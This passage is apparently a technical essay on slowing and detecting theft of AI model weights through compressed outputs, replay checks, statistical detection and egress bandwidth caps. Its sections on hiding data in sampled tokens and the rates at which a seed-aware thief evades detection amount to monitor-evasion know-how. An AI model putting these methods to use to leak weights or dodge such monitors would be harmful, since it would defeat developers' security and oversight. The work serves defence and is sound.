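Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression*, solved this problem by writing GPU programs that always add numbers in the same order. They recovered all 20 test files and a longer 10 MB file exactly. Both sides had to use the same programs and type of GPU. The agreement between them is still fragile, because even with these programs, a more complicated scheme with two models failed to recover some files in 16-bit arithmetic.

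The alternative is to tolerate small differences and use extra bits to limit the errors they cause. Rinberg and colleagues restart the coding about every 64 tokens, which adds roughly 0.125 bits per token, but they say the method needs more work to be robust. They also tried an existing scheme that sends extra bits to correct the differences. On transcripts of the question game, it used 0.75 bits per token, while perfect coding would have used 0.45. The same 0.3-bit overhead would raise the service's 1.45 bits per token to 1.75, and its smallest average rate to about 5.1 Mbit/s.

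### Streaming and message overhead

Users expect to see a response appear as the model writes it. Sending many small messages makes this possible, but each message needs its own header, which takes at least 40 bytes (320 bits) under standard internet protocols. If the inner server sent a message for every ten tokens, each would carry about 15 bits of text and 320 bits of header, or more than 33 bits per token. That is slightly more than sending plain text would take.

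The Redwood Research post suggests combining parts of many responses into one message, for example ten tokens from each of 128 requests. At 1.45 bits per token, the message holds 1,856 bits of text, and a standard header adds 17%, or 0.25 bits per token. Greenblatt would replace the standard header with an 8- or 16-bit number identifying the group of requests, which adds less than 1%. This shorter header requires a new network protocol, but it becomes almost unavoidable at the 0.1 bits per token he hoped for, because the text would then fill only 128 bits, less than half the size of a standard header.

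If the model writes 40 tokens a second, the user sees new text every quarter of a second, which is hardly a nuisance. The server may also have to wait for enough requests to fill a group. Filling a group is easy for a service with 500 million requests a day but harder for one with few users.

Adding 0.125 bits for restarts and 0.25 for standard headers raises the service's output from 1.45 to about 1.83 bits per token, or 57 GB a day. That would average 5.3 Mbit/s, and a busy hour with twice the usual traffic would need 10.6 Mbit/s.

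### The cost of running the weak model

The outer server has to run the weak model once for every token it recovers. Yan and colleagues made the rest of the process so efficient that these runs take up at least 80% of the decoding time. Using a 0.5-billion-parameter model on one H100, a common data-centre GPU, they decoded 43.2 KB of text a second and encoded 81.1 KB. They processed 256 texts at once, so each came out at about 42 tokens a second, faster than most people read.

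At these speeds, the hypothetical service would need about 270 GPUs to decode its terabyte of daily text and 140 to encode it. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, all 410 would cost about $30,000 a day. The service would earn $6.25 million a day from 250 billion tokens at $25 per million, so compression would cost about 0.5% of revenue.

The real cost would probably be higher. The 1.45 bits per token came from a model 14 times larger. If the cost rises in proportion to model size, the service would need about 5,700 GPUs, costing around 7% of its revenue. Both copies of the weak model also have to read the prompt, which in the lawyer's case is 40 times longer than the summary. Yan and colleagues measured speeds on Wikipedia text and code without long prompts, so their results don't include this work. The developer could let the weak model read only part of the prompt, but the model would then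 predict the response less accurately.

When Yan and colleagues had the model predict six tokens per run, decoding became almost twice as fast, but the compressed files doubled in size for Wikipedia text and tripled for code. This tradeoff suits someone who wants to open an archive quickly, but a developer trying to lower a cap needs small files and would do better to pay for more GPUs.

### Keeping data inside the boundary

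Some text doesn't need to cross the boundary at all, so it doesn't need compressing. Prompts are the simplest case, since the outer server keeps its own copies and needs only the request number to match each response to its prompt.

The service can also keep reasoning that customers don't see on the inner servers. At 2,000 tokens of reasoning per summary, as in the earlier example, those servers would have to store about 4 TB of new text a day and keep it for as long as the developer wants to be able to inspect it or the model might need it for a follow-up question. People outside also can't easily read the stored text to investigate a fault. The Redwood Research post suggests having another AI check it and flag what people should see. The post also suggests keeping rejected drafts inside. If the model writes ten drafts and the service selects one, nine tenths of the text can stay on the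 inner servers.

The developer's own researchers can use more data than most customers. Suppose they have the model write a trillion tokens of training data for its successor. At 1.45 bits per token, this is 181 GB, equal to four days of the service's entire compressed output. The post proposes an intermediate zone beside the protected servers where approved researchers can work. One cap limits the data entering this zone from the protected servers, and another limits what leaves it for the outside world. Greenblatt also suggests subsidising heavy customers to move their work there if their results don't need to leave. The disadvantage is that more people and software operate close to the weights, and researchers lose the convenience of working on ordinary laptops.

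None of these compression experiments covered images, audio or long agent runs. For media, the obvious approach is to send instructions instead of the finished product. A minute of speech contains roughly 200 tokens, or 290 bits at 1.45 bits per token, while the uncompressed audio takes 23 million bits. A speech program outside the boundary can read the text aloud, though the strong model would have to describe the intended tone. An image generator outside the boundary can work from a short description. Neither method helps if the model that needs protection is the one that generates the audio or images.

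How much of an agent's output has to leave depends on where its tools are. A programming agent might take 200 steps of 500 tokens each and end with a 2,000-token change to a customer's code. If the code and tests are outside, all 100,000 tokens have to leave, but if they are in the intermediate zone, only the final 2,000 do. Keeping them in the intermediate zone means the customer has to trust the developer with a copy of the code, and the developer has to run unfamiliar software next to the machines it most wants to protect.

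## Checking that responses are what the model would have produced

Compression reduces the number of bits that leave the inference servers, but a thief who controls those servers can still choose every bit. A developer can remove most of that choice by having a trusted machine recompute the responses and compare them with what was sent. This works because fixing the model, the prompt and the sampling seed also fixes nearly every token of the response. The service still sends out as much text as before, but a thief who wants to stay unnoticed can hide data only in the few positions where two uncompromised machines might produce different tokens.

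### Replaying a response

In the scheme Rinberg and colleagues proposed in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, the API server logs every prompt, seed and response. A separate *verification server*, which has its own copy of the weights and is outside the attacker's control, picks log entries at random. It performs a *replay check* on each one by computing what the model should have produced and comparing this with what the customer received.

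The verification server already has the whole response, so it can process the prompt and response in a single pass and get the probabilities for every position at once, rather than generating the response again token by token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput of this kind of processing at three to five times that of ordinary generation.

Suppose the lawyer's summary has again reached "The tenant must", with the same four candidates as before. Most inference software uses the seed to draw a random number for every token, adds it to the natural logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. With invented random numbers, the calculation looks like this:

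| Next token | Probability | Logarithm | Random number | Total | Distance from the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 1/2 | −0.69 | 0.10 | −0.59 | 0.10 |
| give | 1/4 | −1.39 | 0.90 | −0.49 | 0 |
| notify | 1/8 | −2.08 | −0.40 | −2.48 | 1.99 |
| return | 1/8 | −2.08 | 1.20 | −0.88 | 0.39 |

The seed selects "give", although "pay" is twice as likely. A checker who knows the seed therefore expects "give". Without the seed, the checker could not rule out any of the four words, and the choice among them has an entropy of 1.75 bits. Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, scores each served token by its distance from the token the seed selects. A score of 1.99 for "notify" would be hard to explain as an accident, but a score of 0.10 for "pay" might only reflect a slight difference in the inference server's arithmetic.

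The tests covered three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each of nine configurations. The served token matched the expected one more than 98% of the time. When it didn't, usually only two or three tokens were possible. For the two smaller models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect that a server was using the wrong seed.

### Why honest machines disagree

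The differences come from the same GPU rounding that makes it hard to keep two copies of a weak model in agreement. A common cause is a change in the size of the *batch*, the group of requests a GPU processes together, which depends on traffic. Karvonen and colleagues report that Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, ran the same prompt through a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and type of GPUs also matter, and in reasoning models a tiny early difference can lead to a completely different chain of thought. A replay check avoids this problem because it evaluates each token given the text the server actually sent before it.

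Without tampering, responses to the same prompt and seed rarely differ, and the differences occur at particular positions. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the responses as a tree that branches wherever they differ. About 95% of the points in the tree had a single continuation, 5% had two, and 0.2% had more. When they did the same with Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, 99.8% had a single continuation. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from running the model on a busy service.

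The verification server should resemble the inference servers as closely as possible. When Karvonen and colleagues mixed types of GPU, their average score still revealed large faults. But for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, it did not detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a simulated bug that made 1% of the tokens a random choice between the two most likely. On matching hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest misconfigurations. Giving more weight to rare, large differences also helped.

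The reference model also has to match the served model's numerical precision. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* reports that Token-DiFR wrongly flagged honest 4-bit versions of three small models when the reference was the full-precision model. A developer that serves its weights in 4 bits should use the same 4-bit weights for verification.

### Filtering text without the seed

Karvonen had proposed a simpler check in 2024. A small language model reads the outgoing text and calculates its *perplexity*, a measure of how hard the text is to predict, and the developer blocks or flags anything above a threshold. The filter could make many mistakes without much harm. If 100 MB of flagged text went out anyway each day, a thief would need 20,000 days to send the 2 TB that Karvonen assumed for GPT-4's weights.

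However, a reader objected that an attacker can still use the entropy of ordinary text to carry stolen data. The reader argued that a developer who can predict the text well enough to filter it should compress it instead, which puts a hard limit on the number of bits sent. Another reply was that the filter could still help against an attacker who controls only some of the machines, and that a developer could use both filtering and compression.

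With a perplexity filter, a thief could still send about 1 bit per token out of the hypothetical service, so a theft would take 2 to 32 days. Karvonen and colleagues later showed that such a test can easily fail. They reduced a model's weights to 4 bits and adjusted the temperature until the average predictability of its text matched the original's. Tests based on predictability alone then did little better than chance at detecting the change, but Token-DiFR still detected it.

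The filter does have the advantage of needing no copy of the protected weights, whereas every verification server is another machine from which someone could steal them.

### How many bits remain

Rinberg and colleagues describe the problem as a game between an attacker and a *warden*, the rule that decides whether to accept a response. The attacker gets a random string of bits, which stands for weights already compressed as far as possible, and must produce a response from which an outside partner can recover the string. The attacker loses if the warden rejects the response or the partner gets any bit wrong. The attacker and partner can prepare together, and both know the model's probabilities. The partner also knows the seed in one of the game's two versions. A good warden rarely rejects honest responses and leaves the attacker hardly better off than someone guessing the string.

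The guarantee depends on several assumptions about the rest of the system:

- The verification server runs the correct code and does not leak the weights itself.
- The log contains every response exactly as it left, and nobody can alter it afterwards.
- The attacker can't predict or influence which responses the server will replay.
- The attacker can't choose the random numbers used to generate a response.

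The last assumption conflicts with the paper's description of the attacker, in which the outside partner can choose seeds. If an attacker can influence the seed, a response can pass the replay check and still carry information. The API server should therefore generate the seed and log it before the inference server sees the request. Customers could then no longer set their own seeds, an option the paper elsewhere recommends removing.

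Rinberg and colleagues measure the remaining capacity by counting how many tokens the warden would accept at each position. If it would accept N tokens, that position can convey at most log2 N bits. In the lawyer's example, the capacity is 0 bits if the warden would accept only "give" and 1 bit if it would accept either "give" or "pay".

Experiments used four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters and 500 prompts from real conversations, with responses of up to 500 tokens. A token counts as *safe* if it is a plausible result for the seed. An implausible token is *suspicious* if the model still ranks it near the top, for instance among the eight likeliest tokens, and *dangerous* otherwise. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the remaining capacity for hiding data in responses was under 0.5% of what an unrestricted choice of tokens would allow, which slows a thief down by a factor of more than 200.

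Half a per cent of 17.6 bits is 0.088 bits per token. At that rate, stealing the hypothetical service's full terabyte would take 364 days instead of 1.8, and stealing 62.5 GB would take 23 days instead of 2.7 hours. This 200-fold slowdown applies only if the thief could otherwise send gibberish. If compression already limited the thief to 1 bit per token, the slowdown would be about elevenfold.

Larger services leak more data at the same rate per token. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies a similar estimate, 0.1 bits per token, to a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second. The leak could reach 40 Mbit/s, enough to send 1 TB in under three days. This worst case assumes that the attacker controls all of the cluster's output, which is about 140 times that of the hypothetical service.

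A thief could also exploit the three classes of token by choosing among eight suspicious tokens at every position, which would send 3 bits per token without producing any dangerous ones. Sending the 62.5 GB would then take 16 hours. In the results behind the headline figure, fewer than 0.5% of honest tokens were suspicious, so the developer must also react when the share of suspicious tokens rises.

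The tests omit some common conditions. The check was slightly less effective on prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, and the lawyer's prompt is longer still, at 20,000. The tests also left out *speculative decoding*, a popular way to speed up a service, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to approve. Some versions approve any draft token that is likely enough, which would increase the number of acceptable tokens.

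### What the theorems prove

The paper also gives three theorems that bound how much an attacker can send. The first, Theorem 5.1, covers a warden that rejects any response too unlikely for its seed. If the threshold is τ bits per token, at most 2^(τ × length) responses can pass, so the attacker can send at most τ bits per token. This part of the theorem is sound and holds even if the partner knows the seed.

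The theorem's limit on the false-positive rate, (vocabulary size ÷ 2^τ)^length, is of no practical use. With a vocabulary of 200,000 and a threshold τ of 1 bit, the limit for a 500-token response is 10^2500, though no rate can exceed 1. The limit drops below 1 only when τ is above 17.6 bits, and at that threshold the thief can send as much as with no check. A developer therefore has to measure false positives on honest traffic.

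The other two theorems assume that the partner doesn't know the seed and that the warden usually accepts only one token, but accepts q tokens with probability p. Rinberg and colleagues suggest p = 0.02 and q = 2, based on their experiments.

By Theorem 5.3, the attacker can send only slightly more than p × log2 q, or about 0.02 bits per token, because one position in fifty offers a choice between two tokens. The system must derive the random number for each token from the text so far, and the attacker must not have time to search through many possible responses. The seed must also contain more bits than the response could carry, or about 1.1 KB for a 500-token summary.

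Theorem 5.2 adds a stricter condition. A trusted device releases the random number for each token only after the inference server has committed to the previous one. This should leave the attacker with less capacity, but the printed formula gives more:

log2 q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) × log2(q − 1) = 0.86 bits per token

Here h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, and h(0.98) is 0.14. The formula appears to be a mistake. It is the standard formula for the capacity of a two-symbol channel that delivers the wrong symbol with a probability of 1 − p, here 98%. Such a channel is very useful, because the receiver can swap the two symbols. In the proof, however, the attacker has no control over the token in 98% of positions, and the token there will match the intended one half of the time by chance. The symbol is then wrong 49% of the time, and the capacity is 1 − h(0.49), or about 0.0003 bits. The paper's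 appendix uses the same formula for symbols it calls "uniformly random", which is probably where the error began. Setting p to 0.5 confirms the mistake, because the printed formula then gives zero even though the attacker has a free choice at half of the positions.

The table shows what the different values would mean for the hypothetical service.

| Basis | Bits per token | 1 TB | 62.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
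| Theorem 5.2 as printed | 0.86 | 37 days | 2.3 days |
| Measured limit for Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.088 | 364 days | 23 days |
| Theorem 5.3 | 0.02 | 1,600 days | 100 days |
| Theorem 5.2 with the corrected channel | 0.0003 | 300 years | 19 years |

Developers should not plan on 19 years, because that figure assumes the partner has no idea which positions offered a choice. The theorems also treat those positions as independent of one another. Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker might find prompts with more positions that offer a choice.

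### Collecting evidence over many responses

A developer can check for tampering by replaying a small random sample of responses. If a thief has altered 1% of the responses, 460 replays have a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and 12,460 replays have a 99% chance of including at least 100. The larger sample is about one in 40,000 of the 500 million summaries the hypothetical service sends each day. Replaying every response would let the developer hold back those that fail. For requests like the lawyer's, though, this would nearly double the computation, because the verification server also has to process the 20,000-token prompt.

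Recognising an altered response is harder than finding one in the sample. If the warden wrongly marks one honest token in 10,000 as dangerous, about 5% of 500-token summaries will contain such a token. At 12,460 replays a day, this would cause about 600 false alarms daily.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, demonstrated the problem with an alarm that went off at the first dangerous token in a stream of 250 responses. They chose this policy themselves because Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine the scores. The alarm went off in 98.4 to 100% of honest streams, depending on the model, but never for a thief who did not know the seed, because the altered tokens were only suspicious, not dangerous.

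These results also help establish the false-positive rate. The abstract by Rinberg and colleagues puts it below 0.01% of tokens. The body mentions 0.1% twice, once as the share of honest tokens that get the worst possible score before the ranking is taken into account, and once as an example of a rate a developer might tolerate. For Llama-3.2-3B, 98.4% of streams had false alarms, which is about what one would expect if four of the 250 honest test responses contained a dangerous token. If each of those four contained one such token, the rate would be 0.008%, which supports the abstract's figure.

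Ortega-Fernandez and her colleagues propose accumulating evidence instead of reacting to single tokens. Simply counting responses with a mismatch would not work, because 41 to 87% of honest responses had at least one. Their test looks for mismatches at positions where the two leading totals were far enough apart that rounding is an unlikely explanation. The evidence starts at 1, and after each response the test updates it:

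new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ × (A − q))

A is 1 if the response contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ controls how strongly each response affects the evidence. The test sets λ using only earlier responses.

Suppose q is 10% and λ is 2. A response with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 2.8, and one without multiplies it by 0.8. If 10% of responses have a mismatch, the average factor is 1, so the evidence doesn't tend to grow on honest traffic. If half of them do, the evidence typically reaches 200 and sets off the alarm after about 13 responses.

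The test works like betting at fair odds that the server is dishonest. If the server is honest, the chance of ever turning $1 into $200 is at most 0.5%, however long the betting continues. Adding another 0.5% for the chance that q is too low limits the probability of any false alarm to 1%, even if the monitoring never stops. The full method runs seven versions with different thresholds and averages their evidence.

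The researchers calibrated the test on 250 honest responses per model, using half to set the thresholds and half to estimate q. They then simulated 1,000 streams of 250 responses for each setting. No honest stream triggered an alarm. The table shows the results for streams in which a thief was sending data.

| Model | Rate without the seed, bits per token | Median responses until alarm | Rates with the seed, bits per token | Streams that raised an alarm |
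|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.105 | 6 | 0.007, 0.018, 0.036 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.159 | 10 | 0.010, 0.024, 0.046 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.183 | 9 | 0.010, 0.026, 0.047 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.120 | 14 | 0.007, 0.017, 0.030 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The test caught a thief without the seed in every stream, but it often missed one who had the seed and could judge which changes would pass for numerical noise. Hiding was easiest with OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, because they had three to four times as many honest mismatches as the other two models. Both are mixture-of-experts models, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause.

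The results with the seed apply to the hypothetical service because its inference servers receive the seed with each request. To keep the seed from the attacker, the developer would need a separate trusted device that chooses each token from the model's probabilities. Withholding log-probabilities from customers would also block the attacks in this experiment, though slower attacks might still work.

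### A slow leak from the hypothetical service

The highest rate that went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B was 0.0304 bits per token. A thief who used all 250 billion daily tokens at this rate would extract 950 MB a day. Stealing the full terabyte would take about 1,050 days, and stealing 62.5 GB would take about 66 days.

The experiment doesn't show that a thief could continue undetected for that long. The 250 responses contained about 70,000 tokens and could have carried only about 270 bytes of stolen data. Stealing 62.5 GB at the same rate would take 33 billion summaries. If the developer replayed one in 40,000, it would examine around 820,000 of them, over 3,000 times as many as in the test. With that many, it could detect an excess of mismatches too small to notice in 250 responses.

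More monitoring helps only if the developer has a precise enough estimate of how often honest responses contain mismatches. Suppose 12 of 125 honest calibration responses, or 9.6%, contain a wide mismatch. With so small a sample, the cautious upper estimate q is about 21%. A thief could double the rate to 20%, and the evidence would not tend to grow, even over years. If the developer found the same share in 12,500 honest responses, q would be about 10.5%, and the same thief would soon set off the alarm. The developer must collect those responses before the attacker gets in, because otherwise mismatches caused by the theft will be counted as normal.

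Detection could also be harder in a live service than in the experiment. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues ran one request at a time, while a busy service has changing batches and probably more numerical noise. They also resampled all the streams for each setting from the same 250 responses. The false-alarm guarantee holds only while requests resemble those used for calibration, and a thief's partner can choose unusual prompts.

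A developer also has to decide which responses to test together. If the thief uses only 1% of the accounts, almost all the responses in a single test of all traffic will be honest. Testing each account separately avoids this, but each test has up to a 1% chance of a false alarm. A million accounts could produce 10,000 false alarms unless the developer sets a much higher alarm threshold.

### Removing the numerical noise

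These statistical methods are needed only because machines that haven't been tampered with can still produce different results from the same input, and those differences may be avoidable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary inference software gave bit-for-bit identical results when the type of GPU, the software, the number format, the way the model was divided among GPUs and the batch size were all the same. The exceptions were some models with integer weights, where the software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Most of these conditions rarely change while a service is running. The batch size does, but recording it takes only one extra number for each pass through the model.

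The verification server may not need the same hardware as the inference server. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on ordinary processors, and used it to predict every bit of a complete pass through a model with 4 billion parameters.

Another solution is software whose results don't depend on the batch size. According to Cankaya, an early version from Thinking Machines Lab reduced throughput by about 20%, while DeepSeek claims very little overhead for the version it built for its V4 models.

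With exact replay, a single mismatch shows that something is wrong. If the developer replayed one summary in 40,000, a thief who filled whole summaries with weights would get out an average of about 44 MB, less than 0.1% of a 62.5 GB model, before one of them was replayed.

The developer still needs the trusted log and the random sampling, and the recorded batch size has to be correct. A compromised server that could choose or misreport the batch size might influence which token is chosen in some cases where the top candidates are nearly tied. The developer should therefore check batch sizes against the request log or use software whose outputs don't depend on batch size.

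## Enforcing the cap and testing it

The theft times calculated so far assume that the cap keeps working even if an attacker controls every inference server. Whether it does depends on where the developer draws the boundary, which flows the cap covers and what equipment enforces it.

### Where to draw the boundary

Caps add up across sites as they do across servers. If ten sites hold the weights and each can send out 100 GB a day, an attacker using all of them can steal 1 TB in one day, instead of the ten days it would take from one site. To make the theft take ten days again, the developer has to limit each site to 10 GB a day.

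Spare capacity also shortens the guaranteed time. If every site must be able to take over the traffic of a neighbour that goes down, each needs a cap of 20 GB a day, and the guaranteed time falls to five days even though the service sends out no more data than before. A central controller could instead move the failed site's allowance to its neighbour, but then the attacker must not be able to reach the controller.

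Within a site, the developer can put the cap around a server, a rack, a larger enclave or the whole building.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Responses, and data passing between GPUs in different servers | A model spread over several servers needs very fast links between them |
| Rack | Responses, logs and updates | A large service has many racks, and their caps add up |
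| Enclave | The same flows, through one or two exits | Every system that touches the weights has to move inside |
| Site | All of this, plus office traffic and unrelated services | The cap has to be high enough for everything else in the building |

A server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory, so the hypothetical 1 TB model would need more than one. The servers running it constantly exchange intermediate results, and capping that traffic enough to delay a thief would stop the model from running. An enclave avoids this problem because the fast links stay inside it. The enclave must also contain the verification servers and any storage that holds checkpoints, since a thief could copy the weights from those instead.

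The developer can cap transfers at more than one boundary. Brown and colleagues propose limits between internal components as well as at the outer edge. An outer cap is usually too high to delay a theft for long, but it still applies if someone has overlooked a route out of the enclave. A developer can also set different caps for different models. Rinberg and colleagues sketch one such arrangement in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, where the most capable models have the strictest limits and communicate only with a weaker model, which writes the text that customers see.

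### Counting everything that leaves

Responses may be a small part of outbound traffic. The table gives illustrative amounts for the hypothetical service, assuming every request is like the lawyer's, with 20,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens.

| Outbound flow | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Compressed, with standard headers | 57 GB a day |
| Request logs | 200 bytes for each of 500 million requests | 100 GB a day |
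| Administration | 20 people using text terminals at 10 kbit/s for eight hours | 0.7 GB a day |
| Acknowledgements of incoming prompts | 40 bytes for every two packets received | 550 GB a day |
| Backups | One outside copy of the reasoning text stored on the inner servers | 4 TB a day |
| Checkpoint copies and weight deliveries | The whole model, uncompressed | 1 TB per copy |

The acknowledgements are easy to miss because applications don't send them. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, sends them automatically to confirm that data has arrived, typically one small packet for every two received. The prompts come to 40 TB a day, so the acknowledgements amount to almost ten times as much data as the compressed responses. A compromised server can put any data in them, so the cap has to cover them too. The developer can avoid most of this traffic by sending prompts in over a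 one-way link, which physically can't carry anything back. The API server can resend a prompt if no response arrives in time.

The logs are also larger than the responses. The API server already has each prompt and response, so it can write most of the log, and the inference server needs to add only a few bytes. Backups can stay in a second storage room inside the boundary, though a fire could then destroy both copies.

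Legitimate transfers of the model itself are the hardest traffic to accommodate. Sending one copy to another site or a cloud partner takes as much data as 17 days of compressed responses. If the developer raises the cap to allow this, a thief can use the extra bandwidth too. Exempting the delivery route from the cap is worse, because a compromised server could then send the weights out through that route at full speed.

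Rinberg and colleagues recommend restricting and monitoring all outbound channels, with enforced formats, content quotas and rate limits. A fixed format makes the traffic easier to count because a device can reject anything that doesn't match it. But the cap must not depend on the device recognising what the data is.

### Choosing the equipment

The cheapest limiter is a setting in the inference server's operating system. It offers no protection against the attacker assumed here, who controls the server and can switch it off. It may still catch mistakes, such as a script that copies a checkpoint to the wrong place.

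A separate network device is much better. The inference servers connect to it, and it passes on only as much as the cap allows. But the device has its own software and passwords, and if the company's administrators can reconfigure it over the ordinary network, so can a thief who steals an administrator's account. The developer can reduce this risk by allowing changes only from a console attached to the device, with two people present.

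A physically slow link may have no speed setting to change. A port built for at most 10 Mbit/s can carry 108 GB a day, close to the cap in the first example. A serial line at 115,200 bits a second uses two of every ten bits for framing, so it carries about 1 GB of data a day and would need 63 days to move 62.5 GB. The hardware has to be incapable of going faster, because many ordinary network ports can run at several speeds and software chooses between them. But the developer then can't raise the speed by a few per cent when traffic grows.

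To enforce a lifetime limit like Greenblatt's, the developer needs a byte counter that cuts the link when the total reaches the limit. The total has to be kept through a power cut and transferred to any replacement device, or an attacker gets a fresh allowance. An attacker who can't steal the weights could still cause an outage by using up the allowance.

If the developer connects two of these devices in parallel, each set to the full rate, they let through twice the cap. Two in series let through only what the stricter one allows, so an attacker has to defeat both, but a fault in either stops the service.

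### The token-bucket rule

A network device normally enforces a rate with a *token bucket*. Each token is a permit to send one bit, unrelated to a language model's tokens. The device adds r tokens to the bucket every second, and the bucket holds at most b. To send an 8,000-bit packet, the device must remove 8,000 tokens. If there aren't enough, it delays or drops the packet.

At the start of any interval of t seconds, the bucket holds at most b permits, and the device adds at most r × t more before the end. The rule therefore guarantees that

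bits sent in any interval of t seconds ≤ b + r × t

The burst allowance, b, lets the service send short peaks without delay, but it also gives the thief a head start. The least time for a theft becomes

time = (effective size − b) ÷ r

Suppose the developer of the model that serves only 1,000 researchers sets the rate limit r to 32 kbit/s, so that stealing 62.5 GB takes about 180 days. An engineer then sets the burst allowance b to 50 GB so that occasional large exports go through quickly. If the bucket is full, a thief can take 50 GB as fast as the cable allows. The remaining 12.5 GB takes 36 days, so the burst allowance has cut the delay by four fifths. If b were 62.5 GB, the rate limit wouldn't delay the thief at all, and the theft would take about eight minutes on a 1 Gbit/s cable.

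The large bucket doesn't help the developer much either. At 32 kbit/s it takes 145 days to refill, so the service could send a 50 GB export only about twice a year. The rate limits daily exports to about 350 MB each, and a bucket of that size shortens the theft by only one day.

Restarts can invalidate the calculation if the device starts with a full bucket. Suppose the bucket holds 350 MB and the thief can make the device restart once an hour, perhaps through a remotely controlled power supply. About 180 restarts would release 62.5 GB in at most a week and a half. The bucket should therefore be empty when the device starts, even though this will slow the first responses after a power cut.

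### A limiter small enough to prove correct

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program or circuit always behaves as its specification requires. It is practical for small designs, and a token bucket can be very small. The bucket needs a clock, the number of permits, the two settings and perhaps a lifetime total. It doesn't have to read or decrypt the messages, or identify the customer they are for.

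The proof rests on one statement:

permits in the bucket + bits sent so far ≤ b + r × seconds elapsed

The inequality holds at the start, when the device has sent nothing and the bucket holds at most b permits. Each second adds r to the right-hand side and at most r to the left-hand side. Sending a packet leaves the left-hand side unchanged, because it only moves permits from the first term to the second. Since the number of permits can't be negative, the bits sent can never exceed the right-hand side. The engineer then has to prove that the real device follows these steps, including when a number becomes too large for its memory or two packets arrive at once.

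Extra features make this harder. A web page for changing settings, remote updates or a general-purpose operating system can add millions of lines of code that might alter the count. A simple circuit with fixed settings has none of these features, but changing the cap means replacing a part.

In 2019, researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, used a set of tools called Vigor to prove that five network programs met their specifications and could not crash or hang. One was a traffic policer, which limits the rate of traffic passing through it, so verifying a limiter for model weights looks feasible. But the proof would cover only the limiter, so it would not rule out a second cable that bypasses the limiter or a wrong value for b.

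### What Anthropic has disclosed

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls, which were one of more than 100 security controls. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, the company's systems can block the traffic. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected.

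This wording implies that the limits weren't yet that low. Unlike a hard cap, the blocking also depends partly on detecting something unusual. Rinberg and colleagues cite Anthropic as a company that uses egress limiting for strong guarantees against exfiltration, but Anthropic didn't claim that much. In its full report on the new protections, it wrote that the initial implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect".

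The company reported that setting the limits improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because it first had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems. This benefit doesn't depend on how low the limits are.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists egress bandwidth controls first among ten notable security measures. It describes them as network-level restrictions that make theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". The description gives no rate, burst allowance or minimum time, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic designed the protections against most non-state attackers, but not against sophisticated insiders or state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company.

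The same document lists Claude Opus 4.6 as available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. The description of the egress controls doesn't specify whether the four share one limit or each has its own. Separate limits would add up, which could cut the minimum time needed to steal the weights by a factor of four.

Egress limits were still among the ten controls in Anthropic's next Risk Report, according to the security blog rud.is (2026) in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. It also acknowledged that its exposure grows as it adds computing capacity from providers with uneven security. According to the blog, Anthropic says that no frontier AI developer, including itself, can currently keep out sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers.

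### The SL5 draft standard

The most detailed public specification is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government security specialists. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of the five levels in RAND's report on protecting weights. A developer at this level should be able to withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The draft assumes an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

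Their version 0.1, from March 2026, puts all the systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights into isolated zones called *Weight Enclaves*. These sit inside a larger protected network where researchers work and AI models run experiments. The larger network has no connection to the outside world, so the hypothetical service's customers couldn't use a model kept there. The design is meant for a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research.

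The draft adapts a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. One existing NIST control, reproduced in Cloudaware's *SC-31 (2) MAXIMUM BANDWIDTH*, is based on slowing a leak that can't be closed. It requires an organisation to reduce the bandwidth of known covert channels, or unintended routes for data, to a value it chooses. Thiergart and colleagues use two other NIST controls to apply the same principle to the main exit from a Weight Enclave.

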